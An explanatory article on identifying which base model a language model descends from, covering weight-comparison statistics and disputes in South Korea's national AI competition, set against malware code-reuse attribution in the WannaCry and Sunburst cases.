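# Tracing which base model an AI model descends from, compared with malware code-similarity analysis

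## What it means for one model to descend from another

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its abilities depend mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most developers start from a base model, whose weights someone else has published, and change those weights. Many developers name the base model when they publish the result, but others omit it, and a few have presented another group's model as their own work.

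Tracing a model's descent means identifying the base model it came from when the label is missing, vague or false. Malware analysts do comparable work when they link two attacks through shared program code, and they have been doing it for longer.

### Weights, layers and tokenizers

Before training, the weights are random numbers. The training software feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts the next piece, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Two developers who start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if they use the same design and the same text. Copying is therefore the obvious explanation for a close match between two sets of weights.

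The weights sit in layers, which process the text one after another. A Korean model that comes up again below will do as an example. According to *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a technical report by the HyperCLOVA X team at the internet company Naver's cloud business, the model has 72 layers, and inside it a list of 5,120 numbers (a vector) stands for each piece of text. Each layer has two main parts:

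- The attention part lets each piece of text draw on the others. It uses four matrices, or grids of weights: query, key, value and output. The layer multiplies every vector by the first three. How well one piece's query vector matches another's key vector decides how much of the other's value vector flows across, and the output matrix turns the result back into 5,120 numbers. This happens in several parallel "heads", each with its own slice of the matrices.
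- The feed-forward part works on each piece separately and usually holds most of the weights.

Short normalisation vectors, also weights, rescale the signal along the way.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each one a number, following fixed rules. These rules are not weights, but the model's weights include an embedding matrix with one row for each token. Naver's team took tiktoken, the tokenizer of the American company OpenAI, and replaced its rules for joining Korean letters with rules of its own. The team also adopted a rule that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses to separate scripts, and its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, as those of Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen do. Such borrowing is common, so a similar design is weak evidence of where a model's weights came from.

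### Operations that turn one model into another

Six operations account for most of the derived models that an investigator will meet.

- Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, usually a small amount. If W is a matrix in the base model, the fine-tuned model has W + Δ in its place, with Δ usually small beside W. A cheap variant, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves W alone and learns Δ as the product of two thin matrices. The publisher can ship those as a separate file or add them into W.
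- Continued pretraining is the same procedure with far more text, of the general kind that went into the original training. Developers use it to add a language or a field of knowledge, and Δ can grow much larger.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic. The simplest form is a weighted average, αA + (1 − α)B, where A and B are matching matrices from the two parents. The shapes have to agree, so the parents are usually themselves descendants of one base model.
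- Pruning deletes weights, attention heads or whole layers. What remains keeps its old values until somebody trains it again.
- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance 4 where there were 16. Nearly every number changes, but only by rounding.
- Upcycling turns a dense model, in which every weight works on every token, into a mixture of experts. The developer copies each layer's feed-forward part several times, adds a small router that sends each token to a few of the copies, and resumes training so that the copies drift apart. On paper the new model has a different architecture and many more weights. Its attention matrices may still come straight from the parent.

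Publishers also chain these operations. One company may continue a model's pretraining, a hobbyist may then merge it with another model, and a third party may quantize the result before anyone tries to trace its origin.

### A definition of descent

One model descends from another when somebody produced its weights by training or altering the other's weights. Reviewers have disagreed about whether the same two models are related, so the networking company Cisco published a *Model Provenance Constitution* in 2026 to settle such cases, alongside its open-source tool for comparing models. Under it, two models count as related only if an unbroken chain of cause and effect can be traced from the trained weights of one to those of the other. Any of five conditions is enough: training that starts from another model's saved weights, distillation from a teacher model, a mechanical change (quantization,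 pruning, merging or a new file format), an exact copy, or any sequence of these. The document also lists nine specific mechanisms. It does not list upcycling by name, though "structural modification with weight inheritance" seems to cover it.

Cisco's definition does not count shared architecture, a shared tokenizer, shared training data or similar test scores as descent. Llama-2 and OpenLLaMA have the same architecture and tokenizer, but they are independent because their developers trained them separately. The 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2 are also independent, despite their common name and publisher. Two training runs are unrelated even if they use the same random seed. Cisco excludes these cases because a looser definition could extend one model's licence to every model of similar design, and would overwhelm auditors with false matches.

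The Constitution labels doubtful pairs independent because a wrong accusation does immediate harm, while later checks may still catch a missed link. This rule suits someone about to accuse a competitor. It works less well for a government buyer who needs assurance that a product contains no weights from a particular country, because it decides doubtful cases in the seller's favor.

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for auditing who owns a language model, calls a model derived if it inherits "a substantial portion of its learned parameters", and with them its behaviour, from a source model. Cisco's test depends instead on the model's history. The two tests give different results when a developer trains a borrowed model so heavily that little of the original survives, and also when only one component of a large system came from elsewhere. The historical test defines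 descent better, because later training does not change where a model came from, but an investigator can only measure what remains of the original. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, also separates the two, treating descent as a fact about how a model came to be and similarity as a signal that may help to detect it.

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is hard to classify. The Constitution counts formal distillation as a provenance link, but Chang and colleagues add that training on synthetic data alone (text written by another model) currently does not count. In both cases, the new model can learn from an older model's outputs without copying any of its weights. The sections below treat distillation separately from descent because copied weights and imitated answers leave different traces, and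 evidence of one does not establish the other.

### Three questions and two kinds of access

"Where did this model come from?" can mean several things, and they are not equally hard to answer.

A developer who suspects copying wants to know whether a particular model derives from its own. Shao and colleagues write this question as a function of two models that returns 1 if the suspect model derives from the source model and 0 otherwise. The developer has full access to the source model, including its weights and possibly its original training data.

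A buyer or an incident responder may have no particular parent in mind and must search a catalogue of known models for the one the suspect model comes from. Some model will always be the closest match, but it may not be the parent, because each added candidate raises the chance of an accidental resemblance and the true parent may not be in the catalogue.

Comparing a model with other models can refute a developer's claim to have trained it from scratch, if the comparison finds a parent. Finding no parent does not prove the claim, because the parent might be a model that outsiders have never seen. Evidence for the claim has to come from records of the training itself, such as logs and intermediate copies of the weights.

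An investigator's options for any of these depend on access to the model. With weight access (white-box), the investigator has the model's files and can examine every matrix. With query access (black-box), the investigator can only send prompts and read replies. Anyone can download an openly published model, so investigators normally have weight access to it. A commercial service offers only query access, as does a thief who runs a stolen model behind a website. Replies are harder to work with than files because they vary from one run to the next. Shao and colleagues point out that replies also change with hidden instructions to the model or documents the operator supplies alongside the user's question, neither of which changes the weights.

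### Why ancestry matters

Licensing is the most obvious reason to trace a model's descent. Some publishers release weights under terms that may require anyone who builds on them to give credit or avoid certain uses. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) adds that descent from a model trained in a country under export controls can raise further legal questions. Lineage also matters after a security failure, because responders who do not know it cannot tell whether a fault arose in the model itself, in its parent or in the fine-tuning between them.

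A model's descent can also affect its developer's reputation. Shao and colleagues cite a Stanford student group that passed off MiniCPM, an openly published model, as its own, and studies suggesting that a well-known mixture-of-experts model descends from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5.

Governments have begun to write rules about where AI models come from. Splunk's *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility* cites two American examples. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 bars DeepSeek's models from intelligence systems, and a contract clause that the General Services Administration drafted in March 2026 would exclude all AI components from outside the United States. Splunk belongs to Cisco and has a commercial interest in such checks, so its view that these rules mark a lasting shift deserves some caution. But the underlying problem is real, because a model's weights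 can come from a different country than its publisher. The American chipmaker NVIDIA, for example, documents that some of its Nemotron models started from Qwen, which is Chinese.

### South Korea's independence rule

The clearest government ruling on model ancestry comes from South Korea, where the Ministry of Science and ICT runs a competition to choose national AI models. Five consortia entered the first round. According to Digital Today, the project notice called for a domestic model whose makers had done everything from design to pretraining, and excluded derivatives made by fine-tuning a foreign model.

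On 15 January 2026 the ministry announced that it had eliminated Naver Cloud, even though the company's score had put it among the top four. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) confirms that the ministry disqualified it for failing the originality requirement. The problem was its encoders, the components that turn pictures or sound into vectors that the language model can process. According to the ministry's briefing, translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails to Advance* (2026), Naver's own technical report stated that it had used an existing open model's weights unchanged for its video and audio encoders. Digital Today identifies that model as Alibaba's Qwen.

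The ministry applied three tests. The technical test allowed open-source material but required a team, at a minimum, to initialise the weights, meaning reset them to an untrained state, and then do the training itself. For the policy test, the ministry considered whether the country could run and develop the model free of outside control. The ethical test covered licences and proper credit. According to The Korea Times, the encoders that Naver used carried no licensing restrictions. Naver's entry failed because the weights had not been reset.

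Accounts of the details conflict. The ministry said that the encoder weights were frozen, meaning Naver's training never updated them. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* describes a vision encoder with Qwen2.5-VL's architecture that stayed "unfrozen throughout training". The two statements may concern different models. Naver had also presented *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), which has both vision and audio encoders, and Digital Today reports that the company regarded it as its main entry. The conflict matters less under the ministry's minimum condition, because further training on top of Qwen's weights is not a reset either. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* reports the ministry as saying that Naver developed its entry by fine-tuning foreign models, which goes well beyond the complaint about the encoders made at the briefing.

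Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one made up only a small part of the system. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that Naver's explanation came too late for the evaluators to consider. The two definitions above treat this argument differently. Cisco's conditions set no minimum share, so weights inherited in one component would create a link, while "a substantial portion" is open to interpretation. The ministry moved towards a graded standard, promising scoring that would vary with how much of the training a team had done.

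Others objected to the rule itself. In Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argues that what matters is the legal right and practical ability to modify and run a model, and that a country can have both without training from scratch. This is a fair objection to the policy, but it has no bearing on whether the weights came from Qwen. By August the ministry had clarified its criteria for the second round, which still required independent work from architecture through training, according to Money Today (2026). The competition has since reached its third stage, and Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, expects two finalists to be chosen in February 2027.

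Ten outside experts had judged the first round from the teams' technical reports and training logs. Those documents were enough in Naver's case because Naver had disclosed the encoders itself. Another contestant, Upstage, had to answer a public accusation that its Solar model came from the Chinese model GLM, and that argument depended on the models' weights.

### Four kinds of evidence

When a publisher's account of a model's origin is missing or disputed, an investigator can examine the model itself. Weight comparison lines up the matrices of two models and measures how closely their numbers agree. Reordering or rescaling the weights can easily spoil this comparison without changing the model's outputs, so an investigator can also compute invariant fingerprints, which are quantities that stay the same under those changes. If the model's files are unavailable, the investigator can still compare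 its answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. Some developers also plant marks, such as a pattern in the weights or a secret phrase that triggers a fixed response, but these help only if the developer added them before the copy left its control.

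## How malware analysts trace shared code

Researchers have been tracing the ancestry of malicious programs for well over twenty years. An analyst usually has a copy of the program but not its source code, and wants to know whether the same people wrote an earlier program. Much of the evidence comes from code reuse, where the same code appears in two programs.

The analyst removes any obfuscation from the sample, excludes code that many programs share, compares what remains with other samples, and checks how rare the overlap is.

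### Recovering the code

A compiler translates source code into binary code, the instructions that a processor runs, and discards the programmer's comments and function names. In *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity*, Ul Haq and Caballero (2019) reviewed 61 methods for comparing binaries. They point out that the same source code can produce very different binaries if the programmer switches compiler, changes its settings or targets another processor. Even compiling twice with the same settings can produce different files, because the compiler may write the date into each one.

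Most malware authors also pack their programs. A packer hides the code, for instance by encrypting it, and adds a routine that restores it when the program runs. An author can pack one version many times and get files that look unrelated. To recover the hidden code, Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, ran each sample in a virtual machine and recorded what it did. Whenever the program began to execute instructions it had written into memory, their tool saved a copy of the newly written parts.

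In tests on 21 harmless programs and 18 packers, where the output could be compared with the original code, the tool recovered an average of 69% of the original functions. About 27% of the functions in its output were noise, mostly the packers' own code. The missing functions were in the saved memory, but the software failed to detect where they began. An analyst may therefore be comparing incomplete programs. The tool also cannot handle packers that translate a program into a private instruction set, because the original instructions never reappear in memory.

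### Comparing functions

Analysts can easily check whether two files are identical by comparing ordinary hashes, which are short numbers that change completely if one byte of the file changes. But no general procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. Most tools therefore measure similarity, and Ul Haq and Caballero find that methods that tolerate more changes to the code also need more computation.

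Fuzzy hashing is one of the least computationally demanding methods. It summarises each file so that files with long stretches in common get similar summaries, which helps analysts sort large collections. But it treats files as raw bytes, ignoring instructions and functions, and packing or recompiling a program can change most of those bytes.

A function hash works on one function at a time. Ul Haq and colleagues assign a small prime number to each type of instruction and multiply the primes together. If "push" is 2, "move" is 3 and "call" is 5, a function with one push, two moves and one call gets 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 90, whatever order the instructions come in. The hash skips padding instructions that have no effect. It also does not record what data the instructions work on, so different functions can get the same number. The researchers ignored functions of one or two instructions because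 these match by accident too often.

Other tools compare control-flow graphs. They divide a function into blocks of instructions that always run together, and draw an arrow wherever the program can jump from one block to another. Two functions with the same pattern of blocks and arrows may match even if the instructions inside the blocks differ. But the pattern changes if the compiler copies one function into the body of another, which compilers often do to make programs run faster. The most robust methods compare what the code computes, but they are too slow for large programs.

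### Removing common code

Programmers usually use libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions for tasks such as compression or encryption. The compiler often copies these functions into the finished program, so two unrelated programmers who use the same library will produce programs with hundreds of matching functions.

In an invented example, program A has 500 functions, including 320 from libraries. Program B has 400, including 310 from libraries, and program C has 300, including 220 from libraries. The similarity score for two programs is the number of functions found in both divided by the number found in either.

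| Pair | All functions | Score | Without library functions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 300 shared of 600 | 50% | 10 shared of 260 | 4% |
| A and C | 100 shared of 700 | 14% | 60 shared of 200 | 30% |

Suppose malware samples A and B share 300 functions, 290 of which came from libraries. Sample C uses different libraries but contains a third of A's non-library functions. B looks like A's closest relative at first, but C looks closer once the analyst removes the library code. This step depends on a good catalogue of library code. If a library is missing from the catalogue, the analyst may mistake its code for the work of a common author.

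The remaining score does not show whether the ten functions that A and B share are textbook routines that any programmer might write or code that exists nowhere else. To check, the analyst searches for them in other programs, often with a YARA rule, which describes a pattern of text or bytes. A scanner then reports every file that contains the pattern. *Criminal Complaint* (Nathan Shields, 2018), an FBI affidavit, describes such searches on VirusTotal, a Google service that checks uploaded files for malware. Subscribers could run a rule over the latest 75 to 80 terabytes of uploads, typically about 90 days' worth. Code that such a search does not find may still exist in older files or in files that nobody uploaded.

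### Putting versions in order

Analysts who have many samples of one malware family can also try to reconstruct its history as a lineage graph, with arrows running from each version to its descendants. Ul Haq and colleagues treat two samples as the same version if they contain the same set of function hashes. Their program starts with a small version, assuming that software tends to grow, and repeatedly attaches whichever remaining version shares the most functions with one already in the graph. Finally, it looks for functions that a version did not get from its parent. If enough of them appear in another branch, the program adds a second parent.

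Most malware has no reliable development record, so the researchers measured accuracy on 631 releases of 13 open-source programs. Their graphs reproduced 95% of the true order on average. They also compared their method of telling versions apart with BinDiff, a tool that matches functions between two programs. With a similarity threshold of 0.9 for each function, BinDiff wrongly treated some distinct versions as the same in 7 of the 13 programs.

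Twelve of the programs had developed in one or two straight lines. The algorithm scored below its average on the only program with branches that later merged, the text editor Notepad++. It scored 64%, while an older method designed for branching histories scored 76%. The algorithm's most common error was to find a version more similar to the one two releases later than to its immediate successor. For two programs, it also chose the second-oldest version as the starting point. Similarity is therefore a better guide to which versions are related than to their order.

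The method reduced 7,793 real malware samples from ten families to 293 versions. One family, Sytro, went from 1,354 samples to six versions. This is useful for sorting files, but each test used samples from a single family that antivirus companies had already identified. Linking two different families is harder, and two well-known cases show how analysts have approached it.

### WannaCry and the Lazarus Group

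On 12 May 2017 the ransomware WannaCry began to encrypt files on computers around the world and demand payment in Bitcoin. By 15 May Neel Mehta, a researcher at Google, had posted a cryptic message on Twitter pointing to code shared by an early WannaCry sample from February 2017 and a backdoor from February 2015. A backdoor is a program that lets an intruder return to a compromised computer. Security companies attributed this one to the Lazarus Group, their name for the hackers behind the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Matt Suiche, writing as msuiche in *WannaCry*, confirmed the match and identified the older sample as a member of the Contopee family of backdoors.

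The security company Kaspersky published a YARA rule for the overlap. It matches Windows programs that contain both a short sequence of machine instructions and a particular list of 75 numbers.

Vice's *Snippet of WannaCry Ransomware Linked to Suspected North Korean Malware* stressed that the version that caused the outbreak did not contain the shared code. The link to Lazarus therefore depended on showing that the February program was an ancestor of the May one. Kaspersky argued that it was, because both programs targeted nearly the same file types, with about twenty more in the later one. The company thought it possible but improbable that the code was a false flag, copied from Lazarus into WannaCry to mislead investigators, since it seemed to have disappeared from later versions. Anyone planting evidence would presumably have left it where people would find it.

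Companies that examined the same overlap differed widely in their confidence. DW's *As cyberattacks slow, potential N. Korea links* reports that the Israeli firm Intezer was convinced of the Lazarus connection but did not explain its proof, while Kaspersky called the overlap the most significant clue so far and asked others to investigate. About a week later, according to DW's *'Highly likely' North Korea link to WannaCry* (2017), the American firm Symantec judged it "highly likely" that Lazarus had spread WannaCry. By then Symantec was relying on shared tools, techniques and infrastructure as well as code.

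According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged* (2018), American prosecutors filed a complaint a year later, on 8 June 2018, against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who had worked for over a decade for a company tied to North Korean military intelligence. Investigators had obtained about 100 search warrants for some 1,000 email and social media accounts and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to foreign countries.

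Shields explains in the affidavit that each of the 75 numbers is a standard code for an encryption method, which computers exchange when they open a secure connection. The malware picked between 12 and 36 of them at random to make its traffic look like an ordinary secure connection. The same list appeared in malware from the attack on Sony and from intrusions at two Asian banks, but nothing in those samples used it. Shields concluded that the developers had built all these programs from a common library of source code and had left the list in by accident. An unused leftover is good evidence of a common source, because someone writing the code independently would have no reason to include it.

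The FBI also strengthened the link between the February and May versions. The code that encrypted victims' files was nearly identical in both and in an intermediate version from the spring. All three contained similar passwords, such as "wcry@123" and "wcry@2016". The ransom notes in the later two both named "Messi" as their author. The files' metadata shows 156 minutes of editing for the first note and four for the second, which suggests that the second was a copy.

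Other evidence came from internet addresses and online accounts rather than code. Malware that spread the intermediate version received commands from an internet address that the attackers had also used to access an email account involved in other intrusions. Computers at North Korean addresses had connected to another of its control servers. Investigators linked Park to the case through accounts he had used in his own name at work, which had numerous connections to accounts in the name "Kim Hyon Woo", an alias the hackers used. SecurityWeek notes that governments and companies had already linked most of the attacks to Lazarus through code and infrastructure, but that the hackers' mistakes led investigators to Park.

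The U.S. Secret Service's *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted* (2021) describes a later indictment that charged Park and two other men as members of military intelligence units. A complaint has to show only probable cause, and an indictment is also an accusation. Still, the case against Lazarus was much stronger in 2018 than in May 2017, and most of the new evidence came from accounts and servers.

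### Sunburst and Kazuar

In December 2020 the security company FireEye reported that attackers had used Orion, network-monitoring software made by SolarWinds, to deliver a backdoor that FireEye named Sunburst. FireEye did not link it to any known group. Kaspersky's *A Kazual Sunburst* (11 January 2021) reported that Sunburst resembled Kazuar, an older backdoor. Kaspersky had seen Kazuar used alongside the tools of Turla, a hacking group that researchers associate with Russia.

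In its technical report, Kaspersky describes three similarities:

- Both programs wait a long time between contacts with their operators, and both calculate the wait as min + x(max − min), where x is a random number between 0 and 1. Kazuar normally waits two to four weeks and Sunburst 12 to 14 days.
- Both use an altered version of FNV-1a, a public hashing method. After the usual calculation, they combine the result with a fixed 64-bit number, though each program has its own number.
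- Both create an identifier for each victim by combining MD5, another public hash, with an operation called XOR. They feed different information into it and carry out the last step differently.

Kaspersky also ruled out the compiler as the source of the second similarity. Sunburst is written in C#, and the C# compiler sometimes inserts FNV-1a automatically, so two unrelated programs could both contain it. But the compiler's version uses 32 bits and lacks the extra step at the end.

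None of the three matches between Sunburst and Kazuar was exact. The procedures were similar but had different constants and details, whereas the WannaCry overlap included an identical list of 75 numbers. The Sunburst matches are therefore weaker evidence of shared source code, and could equally well come from programmers who had learned the same habits. Kaspersky described one such coincidence as unremarkable but three as suspicious.

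The company published five possible explanations and said it did not know which was true. The same group might have written both programs, or Sunburst's developers might have borrowed ideas or code from Kazuar. Both groups might have bought from the same supplier. A Kazuar developer might have changed teams and taken knowledge and tools along. Or Sunburst's developers might have planted the similarities to shift the blame, as other attackers had done in 2018 with Olympic Destroyer.

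Dates helped to test the last explanation, a false flag. The earliest Sunburst sample with the altered 64-bit hash dated from February 2020, while the first known Kazuar sample with it dated from about November. Sunburst's developers could hardly have imitated a feature that Kazuar did not yet have, unless they had seen an earlier Kazuar sample that no one else had found. Kaspersky therefore considered a false flag less likely. But this argument applies only to the hash, because Kazuar had used the waiting formula and the victim identifier for years and Sunburst's developers could have copied those.

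Three days later, DomainTools' *The Devil's in the Details* (2021) added two possibilities: a contractor who wrote tools for both groups, and a joint operation in which one group broke in and another took over. The company also doubted the false-flag theory, because the similarities were so obscure that a forger could not have counted on anyone noticing them. It suggested that coincidence might turn out to be the most likely explanation. More broadly, it argued that finding out who made a piece of malware does not establish who used it. Kaspersky's decision not to name a group was sensible, because the code alone could not distinguish between these explanations.

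### What an analyst has to ask about shared code

How rare shared code appears depends partly on where the analyst has looked. One Lazarus backdoor investigated by the FBI contained a routine for looking up internet addresses. Much of that routine also appeared in public code samples, but they lacked one step, in which the malware altered the address it received. An FBI computer scientist searched the malware gathered during the investigation for the whole combination and found it in four files, all from malware families already connected to the case. Shields took this as further evidence of common authorship, but the search could not show that the combination was absent elsewhere.

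The analyst also has to find out whether the shared code was ever published or leaked. On 9 May 2017, three days before the WannaCry outbreak, the security company RiskSense published code for testing a flaw in Windows. The British firm BAE Systems found that whoever wrote WannaCry had probably copied part of it. Anyone could have done the same, so nobody treats that code as a clue to who wrote WannaCry. By contrast, the source of the code WannaCry shared with Lazarus was not publicly available, according to Shields. Private sales and leaks are harder to rule out, so he allowed that people outside the original group might have obtained access to the source.

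When two malware programs share source code, this suggests some connection to the people who had that code, because a finished program does not contain its source. But anyone can obtain published model weights, so a match can show where a model came from without showing any contact between the two developers.

Shields considers it implausible that someone without access to the source code copied whole functions out of the finished program. Binary code is full of references to memory addresses, and inserting new material shifts those addresses and breaks the program. An outsider could convert the binary back into source code, edit it and compile it again, but the compiler would rearrange the code, and the result would no longer match the original so closely. This argument is weaker for plain data. A list of 75 numbers is easy to copy, which is why it mattered that the list was present but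 unused in several older programs.

In his 2018 argument, Shields assumes that rewriting binary code takes a lot of work. Language models could weaken the argument by making this rewriting easier. They could also make coincidental similarities more common if unrelated authors ask the same model for the same routine and receive similar code.

Finally, the order of the samples limits who could have copied from whom. If the shared feature appears in A before B, B's developers may have copied it from A, but not the reverse. Both may also have copied it from something older that no analyst has seen. The dates usually show only when a sample was compiled or first noticed, and the code itself may be much older.

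## Comparing files and weights against a baseline

Malware analysts remove library code before counting matching functions, because unrelated programs can share hundreds of library functions. Unrelated language models also resemble one another, since their developers use similar designs, similar text and the same few training methods. An investigator who has a model's files therefore needs a baseline, which is the score that unrelated models get on the same comparison. The accusation against Upstage's Solar model began with a score that had no baseline. An earlier accusation against the Chinese company Huawei had a baseline, but it came from only a dozen models.

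### Checking the files first

An openly published model is a folder of files. Besides the weights, it usually holds the tokenizer's vocabulary, a licence, some code for running the model and a configuration file that lists the model's dimensions. An investigator can read everything except the weights in a few minutes.

The configuration file gives the number of layers, the length of the vectors and the number of experts, if there are any. Fine-tuning doesn't normally change these numbers, so a mismatch makes a plain fine-tune unlikely, though pruning and upcycling remain possible. A match is much weaker evidence of descent, because developers so often borrow designs. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds recent models surprisingly close in structure to GPT-2, from 2019. Upstage's later model Solar Open 2, for instance, uses Kimi Delta Attention layers (Raschka, *A Few Notable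 Open-Weight Models This Week*), which are named after another developer's Kimi models.

The tokenizer is a slightly better clue. A derived model usually keeps its parent's vocabulary, perhaps with additions, because each row of the embedding matrix belongs to one token. But a publisher can replace the tokenizer, train new embeddings and keep every other weight.

Leftover names can be more specific. Some training software records the starting model's name or folder in the configuration file, and a careless publisher may leave it there. Comments and copyright notices in the code may also name another company. However, anyone can edit a text file, and the code that runs a model is separate from its weights. The unused list of 75 numbers in the Lazarus malware was good evidence because the malware's source code was private. Code for running open models is public, and developers often copy it.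 File checks can therefore suggest which models to compare, but the comparison has to use the weights.

### Cosine similarity and correlation

The most direct comparison takes a matrix or vector from one model and its counterpart from the other, such as the query matrices of layer 10. The investigator writes each one out as a list of n numbers, x and y, and calculates how well the lists agree. Cosine similarity is a common measure:

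cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² × √Σ yᵢ²)

The result is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if they have no direction in common. Pearson correlation uses the same formula after subtracting each list's own average, written x̄ and ȳ:

r(x, y) = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / (√Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × √Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

In most of a model's matrices, the weights average close to zero, so subtracting the mean changes little and the two measures nearly agree. For unrelated matrices with n entries each, both should be close to zero, with a typical error of about 1/√n. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries, so the error is about 0.0002. Trained weights are not quite independent of each other, so the real error is somewhat larger, but even a similarity of 0.1 would be hard to explain by chance.

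A descendant's score falls gradually as training moves its weights further. Suppose training adds a change Δ to a matrix W, in a direction unrelated to W. If Δ is d times the size of W, the cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is 1/√(1 + d²). The similarity is 0.995 when Δ is one tenth the size of W, 0.71 when they are the same size, and about 0.10 when Δ is ten times as large.

By contrast, the normalisation vectors, often called LayerNorm weights, are mostly positive, so their average is well above zero. Suppose two unrelated vectors each have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.1. The products xᵢyᵢ then average 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the squares average 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26. The expected cosine similarity is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96, which is close to the 1.00 that an exact copy would score. Pearson correlation separates the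 two cases much better, with about 0 for the unrelated vectors and 1 for the copy.

### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

Upstage unveiled Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025 as its entry in South Korea's national competition. Two days later, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the Korean startup Sionic AI, published an analysis claiming that Solar Open was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His main evidence was the similarity of the two models' LayerNorm weights.

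KoreaTechDesk reports the original cosine similarity as 0.968, while *solar vs glm*, a later re-analysis that disputes the accusation, gives it as 0.99. The two figures may be averages over different layers, but both are cosine similarities of LayerNorm weights, computed without subtracting the mean. By the arithmetic above, unrelated vectors would score 0.968 if their standard deviation were about 18% of their mean, and 0.99 if it were about 10%. Neither score is evidence of copying unless unrelated models score lower.

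The re-analysis subtracted the averages and added two control pairs. The correlation between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01, so Solar appears unrelated to GLM on this measure. The correlation was about 1.0 for GLM and INTELLECT-3, which descends from GLM, and about 0.02 for Phi, an independent model. Each of Solar's LayerNorm vectors has 4,096 numbers, so chance alone would produce correlations of around 0.016 for a single vector.

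The re-analysis reasonably concluded that LayerNorm weights alone cannot settle whether one model derives from another, and pointed to HuRef and REEF, two methods designed to work even when weights have been rearranged. A correlation of 0.01 removes the evidence for copying and makes an ordinary fine-tune very unlikely, since the LayerNorm weights of INTELLECT-3, a fine-tune, closely follow its parent's. But the correlation would not reveal a copy whose weights someone had deliberately reordered.

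Upstage responded on 2 January with a briefing for about 70 people from industry and government, and about 2,000 more watched online. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, made several arguments, some stronger than others.

Kim's first argument was about the size of the evidence. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports him saying that LayerNorm weights make up about 0.0004% of the model. KoreaTechDesk gives the same number as the share of Solar's weights that matched GLM's, which is a different claim. The dimensions in Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) support the Asia Business Daily version. A standard design has two LayerNorm vectors in each layer and one at the end. With 48 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, that makes about 397,000 of the model's 102.6 billion weights, or 0.0004%.

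According to Digital Today, Kim added that the remaining 99.9996% was completely different from other models. That does not follow from the LayerNorm weights' small share of the total, which is a reason to examine the other weights but does not show what an examination would find.

Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar's vocabulary has about 196,000 tokens and GLM's about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. Kim put the overlap at 41%, compared with more than 70% for tokenizers of the same family. His 41% is a share of Solar's vocabulary, and the same tokens make up 53% of GLM's. A fair comparison would also need the overlap between unrelated tokenizers, since they too share many common words. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the charge that Upstage took GLM's tokenizer unchanged. They do not show whether Upstage copied the other weights, which a copier could have kept while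 changing the tokenizer.

The training records were better evidence. Kim showed logs, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and loss curves, which track the model's prediction error. If a model with random weights spreads its guesses evenly over 196,608 tokens, its loss is the natural logarithm of that number, about 12.2. A model that starts from somebody else's trained weights normally begins with a much lower loss, unless its developer has damaged or replaced part of it. Upstage's loss curves began high and fell gradually, while the model's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose. A company could invent a curve, but a consistent series of checkpoints is harder to fake because outsiders can run each one and measure its loss.

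Ko's report has since disappeared. In a later post he wrote that the two models' token embeddings had virtually the same distribution, but he attributed this to their similar structure and training code rather than to shared weights. Matching distributions would not have supported his first accusation anyway, because two lists can have the same average and spread without agreeing at any position. He now complained that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without credit. Kim replied that large developers do not publish their training code, so Upstage could not have reused it. He acknowledged that the company had taken parts of a public codebase for running the model, and said it had corrected the licence wording.

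Upstage described what it borrowed in its technical report, dated three days after the briefing. The company had 480 processors and three months, and it kept its arrangement of experts close to two proven models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5. For each token, Solar selects 8 of 128 experts and adds one that is always active. Unlike GLM-4.5, it has no dense layers at the start. The borrowed design explains why the configuration files look alike, and the ministry's rules allowed it as long as the weights started from random values. The ministry put Solar through an additional check, and Upstage advanced to the second round.

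### Choosing control pairs

The re-analysis used two controls: a related pair involving INTELLECT-3, with a score of 1.0, and an unrelated pair involving Phi, with a score of 0.02. The scores were so far apart that these two controls were enough to discredit the original argument. Most comparisons are less clear and need more controls.

The related pairs should have gone through changes at least as drastic as the ones the investigator suspects. A light fine-tune will score close to 1 on almost any measure, so its score is little help in predicting how a model would score after trillions of tokens of further training. The unrelated pairs should be as alike as possible in everything except their weights. Phi is a fairly easy control because it comes from a different company and has a different design. An independent model with GLM's dimensions, trained on similar text, would be a stricter control.

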